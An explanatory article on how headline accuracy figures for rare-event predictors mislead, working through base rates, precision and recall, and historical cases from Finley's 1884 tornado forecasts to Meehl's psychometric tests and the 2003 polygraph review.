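# How Headline Performance Figures for Rare-Event Predictors Mislead Policymakers

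## What accuracy, precision and base rate mean

A rare-event predictor sorts cases by whether they are likely to have some uncommon outcome and raises an alarm for the likely ones. It may be a forecaster with a weather chart, a questionnaire, a statistical formula or a machine-learning model. Governments and companies use them to warn of tornadoes, choose benefit claims to investigate, find patients at risk of suicide or a fall, and detect illegal images or dangerous requests. The event happens in only a small share of cases, which affects how readers should interpret almost any measure of the system's performance.

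Policymakers usually learn about a predictor from a headline figure, the single performance number in a press release, speech or policy document. A typical example is "97% accurate". Such a figure can be arithmetically correct and still leave readers with a false belief, most often that 97 out of 100 alarms are right.

### The table of alarms and events

A yes-or-no prediction has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the system raised an alarm and whether the event later happened. Counting the cases of each kind gives a two-by-two table, also called a confusion matrix. The table below describes an invented system that screens 10,000 people, 200 of whom go on to have the event.

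| | Event happens | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 160 true alarms | 490 false alarms | 650 |
| No alarm | 40 missed events | 9,310 correct "no" predictions | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Five measures come straight from these cells:

- Base rate is the share of all cases in which the event happens, over a stated period and population. Here it is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%.
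- Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, counting both "yes" and "no" predictions. Here it is 160 plus 9,310 out of 10,000, or 94.7%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 160 out of 650, or 24.6%. Medical papers call it positive predictive value.
- Recall is the share of events that the system catches: 160 out of 200, or 80%. Medical papers call it sensitivity.
- False-positive rate is the share of non-events that set off an alarm: 490 out of 9,800, or 5%. Medical papers tend to give specificity instead, which is 1 minus this rate, here 95%.

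The false-positive rate is easy to mistake for the share of alarms that are false. In the table, the false-positive rate is 5%, but 75% of alarms are false.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain that recall and specificity start from the outcome, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction, whereas precision starts from the alarm. A doctor or an investigator who has received an alarm therefore needs the precision, which is the probability that the alarm is right.

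Most systems give each case a score, and someone chooses an alarm threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. Every number in the table except the base rate and the column totals depends on that choice.

### One system at three base rates

Precision follows from the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

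The top of the fraction is the share of all cases that are true alarms, and the bottom adds the share that are false alarms. For the table above, this gives 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or 24.6% again. This formula is standard. MSD Manuals' *Positive Predictive Value of a Test*, an online calculator for clinicians, uses it with specificity in place of the false-positive rate.

Each row below shows the same system, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, applied to a different population of 10,000 people.

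| Base rate | Events | True alarms | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 490 | 94.7% | 24.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | about 500 | 95.0% | 1.6% |

As the event becomes rarer, precision falls sharply while accuracy rises slightly. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the system works best in the population where more than 98% of its alarms are false.

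An event is 16 times as likely as a non-event to set off an alarm (80% against 5%), so an alarm multiplies the odds of an event by 16 at any base rate. The odds go from 1:1 to 16:1 at a 50% base rate, from 1:49 to 16:49 at 2%, and from 1:999 to 16:999 at 0.1%. At the lowest base rate, an event is still very unlikely after an alarm because the odds were so low before it.

Even if the example system caught every event, its precision at the 0.1% base rate would rise only from 1.6% to 2.0%. The false-positive rate matters far more because it applies to the 9,990 in every 10,000 people without the event. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) note in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* that precision falls towards zero as the base rate does, unless the false-positive rate is extremely small. For half its alarms to be right, the example system would need a false-positive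 rate of about 1.6% at a 2% base rate, and about 0.08% at a 0.1% base rate, which is one false alarm for every 1,250 people without the event.

A simulation by Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, illustrates how much precision can depend on the false-positive rate. They generated artificial price series, put a real jump into 2% of them, and ran two detectors whose settings looked equally strict. The detector with a false-positive rate of 36.1% had a precision of 5.3%, while the one with a rate of 0.27% had a precision of 88.2%.

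### How accuracy fills up with correct "no" predictions

In the 2% population, 93.1 of the 94.7 percentage points of accuracy come from people who did not have the event and got no alarm, and the other 1.6 come from true alarms. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* gives the general formula as accuracy = recall × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate). When the event is rare, the first term is close to zero, so accuracy is nearly equal to specificity.

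A rule that always predicts "no" is 98% accurate at a 2% base rate. That is more than three percentage points higher than the example system, even though the rule detects no cases. Its accuracy is always 1 minus the base rate, so at a 0.1% base rate it is 99.9% accurate. Where the event is common, always predicting "yes" also gives high accuracy. In *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, gives the example of an inbox in which 90% of emails are spam. A filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but lets no genuine message through.

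Compared with always predicting "no", each true alarm adds one right prediction and each false alarm removes one. The example system has 160 true alarms and 490 false ones, so its total falls from 9,800 right predictions to 9,470. A predictor can therefore beat the constant "no" on accuracy only if more than half of its alarms are right. This test counts a false alarm and a missed event as equally harmful, which they seldom are. Van Calster and colleagues observe that in medicine the missed event is typically the worse error. They also show that a wrong set of probabilities can score higher on accuracy than the correct one unless the alarm threshold is 50%.

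The 94.7% accuracy figure can therefore make the system seem better or worse than it is. A reader impressed by it may overlook the 490 false alarms, while a reader who notices that "always no" scores higher may wrongly dismiss a system that finds 160 of 200 people in danger. Whether 490 needless checks are justified depends on how much harm a check does compared with a missed event. Net benefit includes this comparison in the score by subtracting false alarms, weighted by their relative harm, from true alarms.

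Some researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. A system that always answers "no" then scores 50% and the example system 87.5%, whatever the base rate. This removes the reward for always answering "no", but Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* that a system with a low false-positive rate can have good balanced accuracy and still produce a prohibitive number of false alarms when used on a real population.

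### Test sets with more events than real life

An ordinary sample usually contains too few events to measure a rare-event predictor's recall precisely. At a 0.1% base rate, a sample of 10,000 people includes about ten events, so catching one more or one fewer changes the measured recall by about ten percentage points. Developers therefore gather as many events as they can find and add a manageable number of non-events. The resulting test set is enriched, meaning it has a far larger share of events than the population in which the system will be used.

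Enrichment need not distort recall or the false-positive rate, since each uses only one column of the table, but it does distort precision. The example system has 94% precision on a test set that is half events. That figure is accurate for the test set, but the same system would have a precision of 1.6% in a population with a 0.1% base rate. Huang and colleagues state the rule that recall and the false-positive rate carry over from one population to another, but precision does not. The remedy is to put the test's recall and false-positive rate into the formula with the real base rate.

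That remedy works only if the test measured the false-positive rate accurately, and an enriched test set may contain too few non-events for that. Suppose a test includes 100 non-events and the system raises no alarm for any of them. Its precision on the test is 100%. But a system with a true false-positive rate of 3% would also raise no false alarms in about one in twenty such tests, so the result can't confidently rule out a 3% rate. With 80% recall and a 0.1% base rate, that rate would mean a precision of 2.6%.

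Applying a test set's recall and false-positive rate to a real population assumes that the people in the two are similar. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats recall and specificity as stable for practical purposes, but allows that study design and the make-up of the population can shift them. A test set that pairs severe, obvious events with perfectly healthy people is easier to classify than a real population, where many cases fall in between. Recall will then look too high and the false-positive rate too low, and correcting for the base rate fixes neither.

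External validation tests the predictor on people or places that played no part in building it. This guards against a system that has merely learned the quirks of its own data, but it does not by itself correct for enrichment. If events also make up half the cases in a test at a new hospital, the precision from that test would be just as far from the precision in use.

### Figures without a period, population or threshold

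Precision depends on the period a prediction covers. Suppose 2% of people have the event in a year and events are spread evenly over the months, so the monthly base rate is about 0.17%. If the system screens everyone monthly, still with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and an alarm counts as right only when the event follows within that month, precision drops from 24.6% to 2.6%. If each month's errors were independent, 46% of the people who never have the event would get at least one alarm during the year. In practice the same people tend to set off alarms repeatedly, so the true share would be lower, but the 5% rate alone doesn't show how many people would get a false alarm over the year.

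Omitting the population is similarly misleading, and averaging over several populations does not help. If an agency used the example system on 10,000 people with a 2% base rate and 100,000 people with a 0.1% base rate, it would get 240 true alarms and 5,485 false ones, an overall precision of 4.2%. That figure is far too low for the first group and more than double the actual precision for the second. Populations also change after a test. The ICO warns that a system's accuracy on last year's customers may not last, partly because people change their behaviour in response to the system.

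The choice of alarm threshold leaves the most room for selective quotation. In the earlier example of 10,000 people with a 2% base rate, a stricter threshold might cut recall to 40% and the false-positive rate to 0.5%. That would give 80 true alarms and 49 false ones, for a precision of 62% and an accuracy of 98.3%. A looser threshold might raise recall to 90% and the false-positive rate to 15%, giving 180 true alarms, 1,470 false ones and a precision of 11%. A seller could advertise "90% recall" and "62% precision" for the same product, and each claim would be true at some threshold, but none of the three thresholds gives both.

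### AUROC and calibration

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event. Suppose two people who had the event score 0.9 and 0.4, and two who did not score 0.6 and 0.1. Pairing each person who had the event with each who did not gives four pairs. The person who had the event scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC covers every threshold at once, and *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) finds that its meaning does not depend on how rare the event is. A model that always predicts "no" therefore gets only 0.5, even when the event is very rare. But because AUROC is not tied to a threshold or a base rate, it cannot show how many alarms will be false. Jaspers and colleagues consider this a serious gap for rare events. Van Calster and colleagues reply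 to such critics that AUROC is not misleading, since it measures only ranking, but they agree that no value of it is high enough to prove a system useful.

A system is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives 1,000 people a 10% risk and about 100 of them have the event, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 20 do, its risks are five times too high, even if it ranks people perfectly. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change the AUROC but would make the risks useless for decisions. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) note in *Calibration* that a model built where the event is common may overestimate risk where it is rarer, so that a fixed alarm threshold flags too many people. Good calibration is not enough on its own, because a system that gives everyone a 2% risk in a population with a 2% base rate is perfectly calibrated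 on average but cannot distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones.

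## Tornado forecasts and the first dispute over accuracy, 1884–1950

The first sustained argument about how to score a rare-event predictor was over tornado forecasts in the United States. In March 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began experimental forecasts for 18 districts in the centre and east of the country. Twice a day he studied the weather map and labelled each district favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. He counted these labels as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado", and in July he published the percentages that had come true, generally above 95%.

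Finley listed his results by month. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, the standard history of the dispute, pooled them into one table, in which each case is one district in one forecast period:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No alarm | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's forecasts were correct 2,708 times out of 2,803, an accuracy of 96.6%, but 2,680 of the correct forecasts were for no tornado. Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of the cases.

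The next month, *Science* published a letter signed "G", who wrote that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95% (quoted in Beh 2024, *Looking Into the i of the Storm*). Beh suspects that G was Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, who published a longer critique in September. Gilbert calculated that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been 98.2% accurate.

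Gilbert also wrote, in a passage that Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reprints, that this strategy would have beaten Finley in every period he reported. Finley's own counts show one exception:

| Forecasts | Alarms | True alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of "always no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8-hour | 43 | 6 | 14% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| April, 8-hour | 25 | 11 | 44% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
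| May, 8-hour | 10 | 8 | 80% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| May, 16-hour | 22 | 3 | 14% | 95.2% | 98.1% |

Forecasts beat "always no" on accuracy when more than half of their alarms are right, as Finley's were in the eight-hour forecasts for May. Those forecasts included only ten alarms, too few to prove much. But the table shows that accuracy depends only weakly on the quality of the alarms, since it varied by about four percentage points while precision ranged from 14% to 80%.

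### The measures of Gilbert, Peirce and Doolittle

Gilbert thought that Finley's work showed "encouraging progress", and he proposed two better ways to score it. His "ratio of verification" leaves out the correct "no" forecasts and divides the true alarms by all the cases in which a tornado was forecast, observed or both:

28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228

Gilbert saw that this ratio still depends on how common the event is. If "no tornado" is treated as the event to be forecast, the same calculation gives 0.966. He therefore worked out how many alarms would have been right by luck. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of 2,803 cases, so 100 alarms scattered at random would have hit about 100 × 51 / 2,803, or 1.82 of them. Subtracting these lucky hits from the top and bottom of the fraction gives his "ratio of success":

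(28 − 1.82) / (123 − 1.82) = 0.216

This ratio comes to 0.216 whether the event is "tornado" or "no tornado".

The logician Charles Sanders Peirce offered a different measure that November in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions* (1884). He imagined that an infallible witness had answered a share *i* of the questions, and that an ignorant witness had answered the rest, saying "tornado" at a fixed rate *j* whatever the weather. The infallible witness catches every tornado and raises no false alarms, so the combined results would be:

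recall = *i* + (1 − *i*) × *j*

false-positive rate = (1 − *i*) × *j*

Subtracting one line from the other leaves *i*, so Peirce's measure is recall minus the false-positive rate. For Finley's forecasts, this is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523. His table is what would be expected if an infallible witness made 52.3% of the forecasts and someone guessing at random made the rest, saying "tornado" about 5.5% of the time.

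Myrick Doolittle, a mathematician, started from the product of precision and recall, 0.28 × 0.549 = 0.154. Like Gilbert, he then removed the lucky hits throughout:

(28 − 1.82) / (100 − 1.82) × (28 − 1.82) / (51 − 1.82) = 0.142

Since 0.142 is 92% of 0.154, Doolittle attributed 92% of Finley's success with tornadoes to skill and the rest to chance. For the "no tornado" forecasts, he put the share due to skill at only 14.7%. Murphy points out a flaw in Doolittle's measure. A forecaster who is wrong every time scores a perfect 1, because the formula squares the association between forecast and outcome and so loses its direction.

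### Why the scores differ

Finley had 26.2 more true alarms than expected by chance, and three of the four scores compare that surplus with different totals. Gilbert's ratio of success divides it by 121.2, a total that includes nearly all the false alarms. Peirce's measure amounts to dividing it by 50.1, the surplus a perfect forecaster would have had. Doolittle multiplied two fractions below 1, one for precision and one for recall, so a low value for either reduces his score.

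The choice matters most when a forecaster considers warning more freely. Suppose Finley had lowered his alarm threshold and caught 40 of the 51 tornadoes, at the price of 300 false alarms:

| Measure | Finley's forecasts | Freer warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 88.9% |
| Gilbert's ratio of verification | 0.228 | 0.114 |
| Gilbert's ratio of success | 0.216 | 0.098 |
| Peirce's measure | 0.523 | 0.675 |
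| Doolittle's measure | 0.142 | 0.076 |

Only Peirce's measure improves. The 12 extra hits add 24 percentage points to recall, while the 228 extra false alarms add only 8 points to the false-positive rate, because that rate is calculated over a much larger number of tornado-free cases. In Peirce's measure, one more hit offsets as many as 54 false alarms because there are about 54 tornado-free cases for every tornado. The measure does not account for the damage tornadoes cause or the burden of taking shelter.

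### The information in Finley's alarms

Tornadoes followed 28% of Finley's alarms and 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts. The base rate was 1.8%, so a tornado was about 15 times as likely after an alarm as it was overall. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have been more accurate, but it could not have identified which districts were in danger on a given day.

It is less certain how much of this was forecasting skill. Halbert suspects that Finley did no better than someone who relied on where and when tornadoes usually occur, since Finley built his forecasts on records of these patterns. Nobody has scored that method on the 1884 data, but geography alone could hardly account for the result. Each district had about 156 forecast periods. Even if all 51 tornado cases had fallen in two districts, and a forecaster had always warned those two, only about 16% of the warnings would have been correct.

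Later readers have also overstated Finley's success. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, computes an odds ratio of 45 from the table and explains it as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit. The odds of a hit were 28 to 72. The figure of 45 comes from dividing those odds by the odds of a tornado after a "no tornado" forecast, which were 23 to 2,680.

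### Peirce's profit formula

Peirce's short paper also contained a way to judge forecasts by their consequences. Let *p* be the profit from a true alarm, such as lives and property saved, and *l* the loss from a false one. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a medical paper that traces a modern method back to Peirce, gives his formula as:

average profit per forecast = (*p* × true alarms − *l* × false alarms) / all forecasts

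For Finley this is (28*p* − 72*l*) / 2,803. A forecaster who never warns scores zero, so Finley's alarms were worth issuing if a true alarm did more than about 2.6 times as much good as a false one did harm. The freer warnings imagined above would add 12 hits and 228 false alarms, so the change would be worthwhile only if a true alarm did more than 19 times as much good as a false one did harm.

The formula also explains the result that Gilbert found damaging. Comparing accuracies amounts to setting *p* and *l* equal. Finley's score is then −44 / 2,803, or about −1.6 percentage points, the same as the difference between his accuracy and that of "always no". Murphy thinks the formula was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts. Dividing it by *p* gives net benefit, which medical researchers adopted more than a century later.

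In 1890 a writer named Nichols took up the same question for rain forecasts. He argued that forecasts should be compared with what people would gain or lose by relying on experience and the look of the sky. Weak evidence could justify a tornado warning but not an ordinary forecast, he wrote, because "it is not simply the likelihood of the event but its relative importance" that matters. The Signal Corps had already made its own judgement about false alarms in 1887, when, according to Nautilus, a superior who believed tornado forecasts would do harm ordered Finley to stop issuing them.

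### Newspapers and later critics

High percentages kept circulating despite the criticism in scientific journals. A Washington dispatch, apparently from October 1885 and included in Reshaping the Tornado Belt's *Rochester Tornado Washington Signal Service Response*, called the percentage of verification "already gratifying". In May 1886 the New Zealand Times, in *Predicting Tornadoes*, reported that 3,201 of 3,228 "predictions of tornadoes" made in 1884 had come true, which would mean a precision of 99%. This wording presented the accuracy of all the forecasts as the success rate of tornado alarms. Nearly all of the forecasts must have been predictions of no tornado, because the same article said that only 18 of 38 predictions "that tornadoes would occur" in two months of that year had succeeded.

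Finley also asked several people to re-examine his results, including the meteorologist H. Allen Hazen. In *Verification of Tornado Predictions*, published in the *American Journal of Science* in August 1887, Hazen scored the forecasts for June 1885, which had produced 8 true alarms, 32 false alarms and 13 misses. These forecasts scored 15% on Gilbert's ratio of verification. Hazen objected that a tornado five miles outside a warned district counted twice against the forecaster, as a false alarm in that district and a miss in the neighbouring one. He gave full credit for storms near the centre of a warned district and partial credit for those farther away, included other destructive storms at a lower weight, and arrived at 49%.

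The objection about distance was sound, but Hazen chose his weights as a "working hypothesis" after studying where the storms had occurred, and he was scoring the forecasts at the forecaster's own request. His result mainly shows how much a score depends on the definition of a success. Meteorologists still face the double penalty he described. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) addresses it by counting a storm as correctly forecast if it occurs within a window about 33 kilometres wide, and then applies Gilbert's ratio of verification.

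Hazen also questioned which non-events to count. Tornadoes are very unlikely on a random day, but he estimated that on about 50 days a year they were very likely somewhere. On those days, correctly leaving a district out of the warning takes some knowledge. If a table mixes those days with calm ones, correct forecasts of no tornado count the same on both, and a forecaster can raise his accuracy figure just by including more calm days.

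G. E. Curtis, who also scored the June 1885 forecasts, blamed the fixed districts. He proposed a warning area of 400 by 600 miles, placed each day where the danger seemed greatest. He recognised that a larger area would include more tornadoes but might also alarm more people for each person it helped.

In 1888 Doolittle corrected accuracy itself for chance, which gave Finley a score of 0.355, but he denied that the result had any scientific value. He thought averaging forecasts of tornadoes with forecasts of their absence could not produce a useful figure, and that correcting the average for chance only made its "worthlessness less apparent". In 1893 the climatologist Wladimir Köppen also considered it impossible to express the worth of a forecast in one number. He preferred to show what weather had followed each kind of forecast. For Finley, that means reporting that tornadoes followed 28%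 of his forecasts of a tornado and 0.9% of his forecasts of no tornado.

Meteorologists largely forgot these papers and later reinvented the measures in them. Gilbert's ratio of verification was reintroduced as the "threat score" in 1949 and as the "critical success index" in 1975. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (2026) uses it under the second name to test forecasts of tornado conditions over Oklahoma. Peirce's measure became Youden's index in medicine and the "true skill statistic" in meteorology. The chance-corrected accuracy that Doolittle disowned is now called the Heidke skill score, after a 1926 paper. Some fields have restored the older names. For example, *Verification of operational solar flare forecast* (2017), a study of Japanese space-weather forecasts, lists a Gilbert skill score and a Peirce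 skill score.

### Brier's score for probability forecasts

All these measures require a plain yes-or-no forecast. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) dealt with forecasts such as "a 30% chance of rain". Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, worried that scoring rules tempted forecasters to hedge by issuing whatever forecast would score best, even if they did not believe it. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to hedge.

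His score takes the difference between the forecast probability of each outcome and what happened, coded as 1 or 0, squares it, adds up the squares and averages them over all forecasts. For a yes-or-no event the two outcomes contribute equally, so the usual modern version counts only one of them and is half of Brier's original:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. (On Brier's original scale the worst is 2.)

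If an event has a true probability *q* and the forecaster announces *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so an honest forecast of the true probability gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his original scale, while a forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

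Brier also compared forecasts with observed frequencies, an early check of calibration. In a series of 85 forecasts, rain fell in only half of the cases where forecasters had given it a probability of 80% or more.

For rare events, however, the score has much the same weakness as accuracy. If an event happens 1% of the time and a forecaster always says 1%, the score is 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01², or 0.0099. That looks nearly perfect on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), although the forecaster has not distinguished any case from any other. The errors are tiny in the 99% of cases where the event doesn't happen, and the large errors in the other 1% are too few to raise the average much. Always saying 0% would score nearly the same, 0.0100.

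A Brier score for a rare event therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a constant forecast at the base rate. For Finley's table, the constant forecast scores 0.0179. His yes-or-no forecasts, read as probabilities of 100% and 0%, score 0.0339, which is much worse. If he had instead said 28% wherever he raised an alarm and 0.9% everywhere else, he would have scored 0.0153, which is 14.2% lower than the constant forecast's score. Doolittle had calculated the same 14.2% in 1884. Finley could not have matched those probabilities exactly at the time, because they were known only afterwards.

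## Base rates in psychological tests and security screening, 1955–2003

Gilbert's objection to Finley came up again in clinical psychology about seventy years later. American hospitals and clinics were using scores from long batteries of tests to decide which patients were psychotic, brain-damaged or likely to commit suicide. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) asked whether these decisions were better than those a psychologist could make from the base rate alone.

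Meehl and Rosen called a test efficient only if it led to more correct decisions than the base rate alone. For a rare condition, the test must therefore be right more often than simply assuming that no patient has it. Readers of the published studies could seldom make this comparison because, as Meehl and Rosen complained, base rates were "virtually never reported".

### Meehl and Rosen's condition

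As with Finley's forecasts, a test makes fewer errors than a constant "no" only if its true alarms outnumber its false ones:

base rate × recall > (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Rearranging gives a form that separates the population from the test:

base rate / (1 − base rate) > false-positive rate / recall

Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, applied this to a sign that picks out 85% of psychotic patients and has a false-positive rate of 15%, in a setting where 10% of patients are psychotic. The left side is 0.11 and the right side is 0.18, so the sign fails. These are the errors for 1,000 patients:

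| | Psychotic patients missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the sign | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Calling nobody psychotic | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Meehl assumed that the sign was valid, meaning that psychotic patients show it more often than others, and that the rates were exact rather than estimates from a small sample. He thought the most surprising result of the algebra was probably that a valid test could still increase the number of clinical mistakes.

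The same sign would make fewer errors than calling nobody psychotic in any setting where more than 15% of patients were psychotic. On a ward where 40% were, it would make 150 errors per 1,000 patients instead of 400. A test's publisher therefore needs to know a clinic's base rate to tell the clinic whether the test will reduce its errors.

Meehl also showed that a revision that seems to improve a test can increase its total errors. If psychologists revised an index of schizophrenia so that its recall rose by 20 percentage points and its false-positive rate by 5, Peirce's measure, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, would improve by 15 points. But among 1,000 outpatients, 100 of them with schizophrenia, the revised index would detect 20 more cases and raise 45 more false alarms, a net increase of 25 errors.

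These calculations treat a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Meehl acknowledged in a footnote that this might not hold for diagnosis, and that anyone who could say how much worse one error was than the other could put that ratio into the condition. The psychosis sign gives 85 true alarms and 135 false ones, so it is worth using if missing a psychotic patient is more than about 1.6 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone psychotic. Peirce's profit formula gives the same threshold.

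An inefficient test can still be informative. In Meehl's example, 39% of patients with the sign are psychotic, compared with 2% of those without it. A clinic might well benefit from using the sign to choose whom to interview at length, rather than to make the diagnosis.

For very rare events, though, even this use becomes doubtful. Meehl knew of an outpatient clinic that had treated about 5,000 people over eight years without a suicide, and he doubted that its psychologists should spend time looking for signs of suicide in test results. The risk may still have been above zero, since a true rate of 0.06% would produce no suicides among 5,000 patients about one time in twenty. But at that rate, a sign with 85% recall and a 15% false-positive rate would flag about 750 of the patients, only two or three of them correctly.

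Common conditions create the opposite temptation. Meehl observed that it is safe to write that a psychiatric patient has some trouble relating emotionally to others, because nearly all psychiatric patients do. He proposed the name "Barnum effect" for descriptions that seem successful because they are trivial. Such statements can lend credibility to a few specific and possibly wrong claims in the same report, much as Finley's 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado did for his 100 tornado forecasts.

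### Mistaking recall for precision

Meehl and Rosen had noticed that if 85% of psychotic patients showed a sign, their fellow psychologists tended to assume that a patient with the sign was 85% likely to be psychotic. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a 1993 paper, describes this mistake as equating two inverse probabilities. The psychologists were mistaking recall for precision. The two are equal only when there are as many false alarms as missed cases, and for a rare condition there are usually far more false alarms.

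The mistake is ignoring the base rate, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. Many later experiments found it in judgements about hypothetical cases. In some other experiments, people used base rates only when the experimenter supplied them, and then even irrelevant ones influenced their answers. Printing a base rate next to a performance figure may therefore mislead readers if it belongs to the wrong population.

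Doctors also neglect base rates. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, published in 2026, found this to varying degrees in many surgeons' answers to clinical scenarios. In one scenario, a patient with a 5% chance of a fractured scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, has a positive CT scan. The scan detects 85% of fractures but also comes back positive for 25% of patients without one. The chance of a fracture after the positive scan is only about 15%, so a surgeon who took it to be 85% would overestimate it nearly sixfold.

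People do not always err in this direction. According to *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, an overview of the field, the first wave of research, led by Ward Edwards, found that people were too conservative and changed their estimates too little in response to new evidence. A second wave, led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, found that people often ignored base rates. In the scaphoid case, a conservative surgeon would stay near 5%, while one who neglected the base rate would end up near 85%. *Effect of Teaching Bayesian Methods*, a randomised trial with medical students, reports that clinicians' estimates in earlier studies were usually too conservative or simply prone to error. Not every official who reads a headline figure may therefore overrate the alarms, although someone who sees only the recall and no base rate has little else to go on.

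Psychologists have tried to prevent such errors by replacing percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts from a single imagined group. Here is the scaphoid case in that form:

- Of 100 patients, 5 have a fracture, and about 4 of them have a positive scan.
- Of the 95 patients without a fracture, about 24 also have a positive scan.
- So about 4 of the 28 patients with a positive scan have a fracture.

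The arithmetic is easier because the counts already include the base rate. With percentages, the reader has to multiply the recall by the number of people with the condition, and the false-positive rate by the number without it, before comparing the two. Whole numbers alone are not enough, because figures such as "85 of 100 fractures and 25 of 100 healthy wrists" make the two groups the same size and so leave out the base rate.

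*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that earlier studies had shown some people, including clinicians, to be more comfortable with natural frequencies, so its experiment gave radiologists each number as both a decimal and a natural frequency, for example 0.005 and 5 in 1,000. The radiologists saw the base rate of breast cancer, the recall and false-positive rate of an imaginary computer-aided detection system, and the system's result for a mammogram. They then moved a slider to show how likely cancer was. The researchers withheld the mammogram itself, so the task tested how radiologists interpret an alarm rather than how well they read images. The likelihood is hard to estimate by intuition. At a base rate of 5 in 1,000, only about 4% of alarms from a system with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would be correct.

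### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Base rates became a national policy issue in the United States through the polygraph, or lie detector. The machine records heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from these recordings whether the person is lying. Police and security agencies use it to investigate particular events. Some agencies also use it to screen applicants or employees whom nobody suspects of anything in particular.

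The Department of Energy runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. In 1998 intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets from them, and in March 1999 the department began its first polygraph screening, of about 800 people. Later that year Congress ordered the department to screen 13,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). Bill Richardson, the energy secretary, replied that testing 800 would be enough, but Congress expanded the programme again in 2000. Many laboratory scientists objected that the method lacked a scientific basis. In 2001 Congress told the department to redesign the programme and take account of a review the National Academy of Sciences was already conducting.

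The result was the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Its central example is a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, screened at two alarm thresholds. The first four rows below are the Council's figures, and the others are calculated from them.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
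| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 99.5% |

At the sensitive setting, investigators would have to clear about 200 loyal employees for every spy they found. At the strict setting, they would have few loyal employees to clear, but 8 of the 10 spies would keep their jobs and have a passed test on their record. The Council noted that the strict setting would classify more than 99.5% of employees correctly. An agency could truthfully quote that figure even though the test missed most of the spies. Declaring every employee loyal would be more accurate, at 99.9%, and would find no spies.

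Passing the test at the strict setting also lowers the probability that an employee is a spy only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

Both columns describe the same test, which has what the Council called an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is an AUROC, so it measures only how well the test ranks spies above loyal employees. A reader could easily mistake it for the share of verdicts that are correct, but that share is not 90% at either setting, and precision is below 5% at both.

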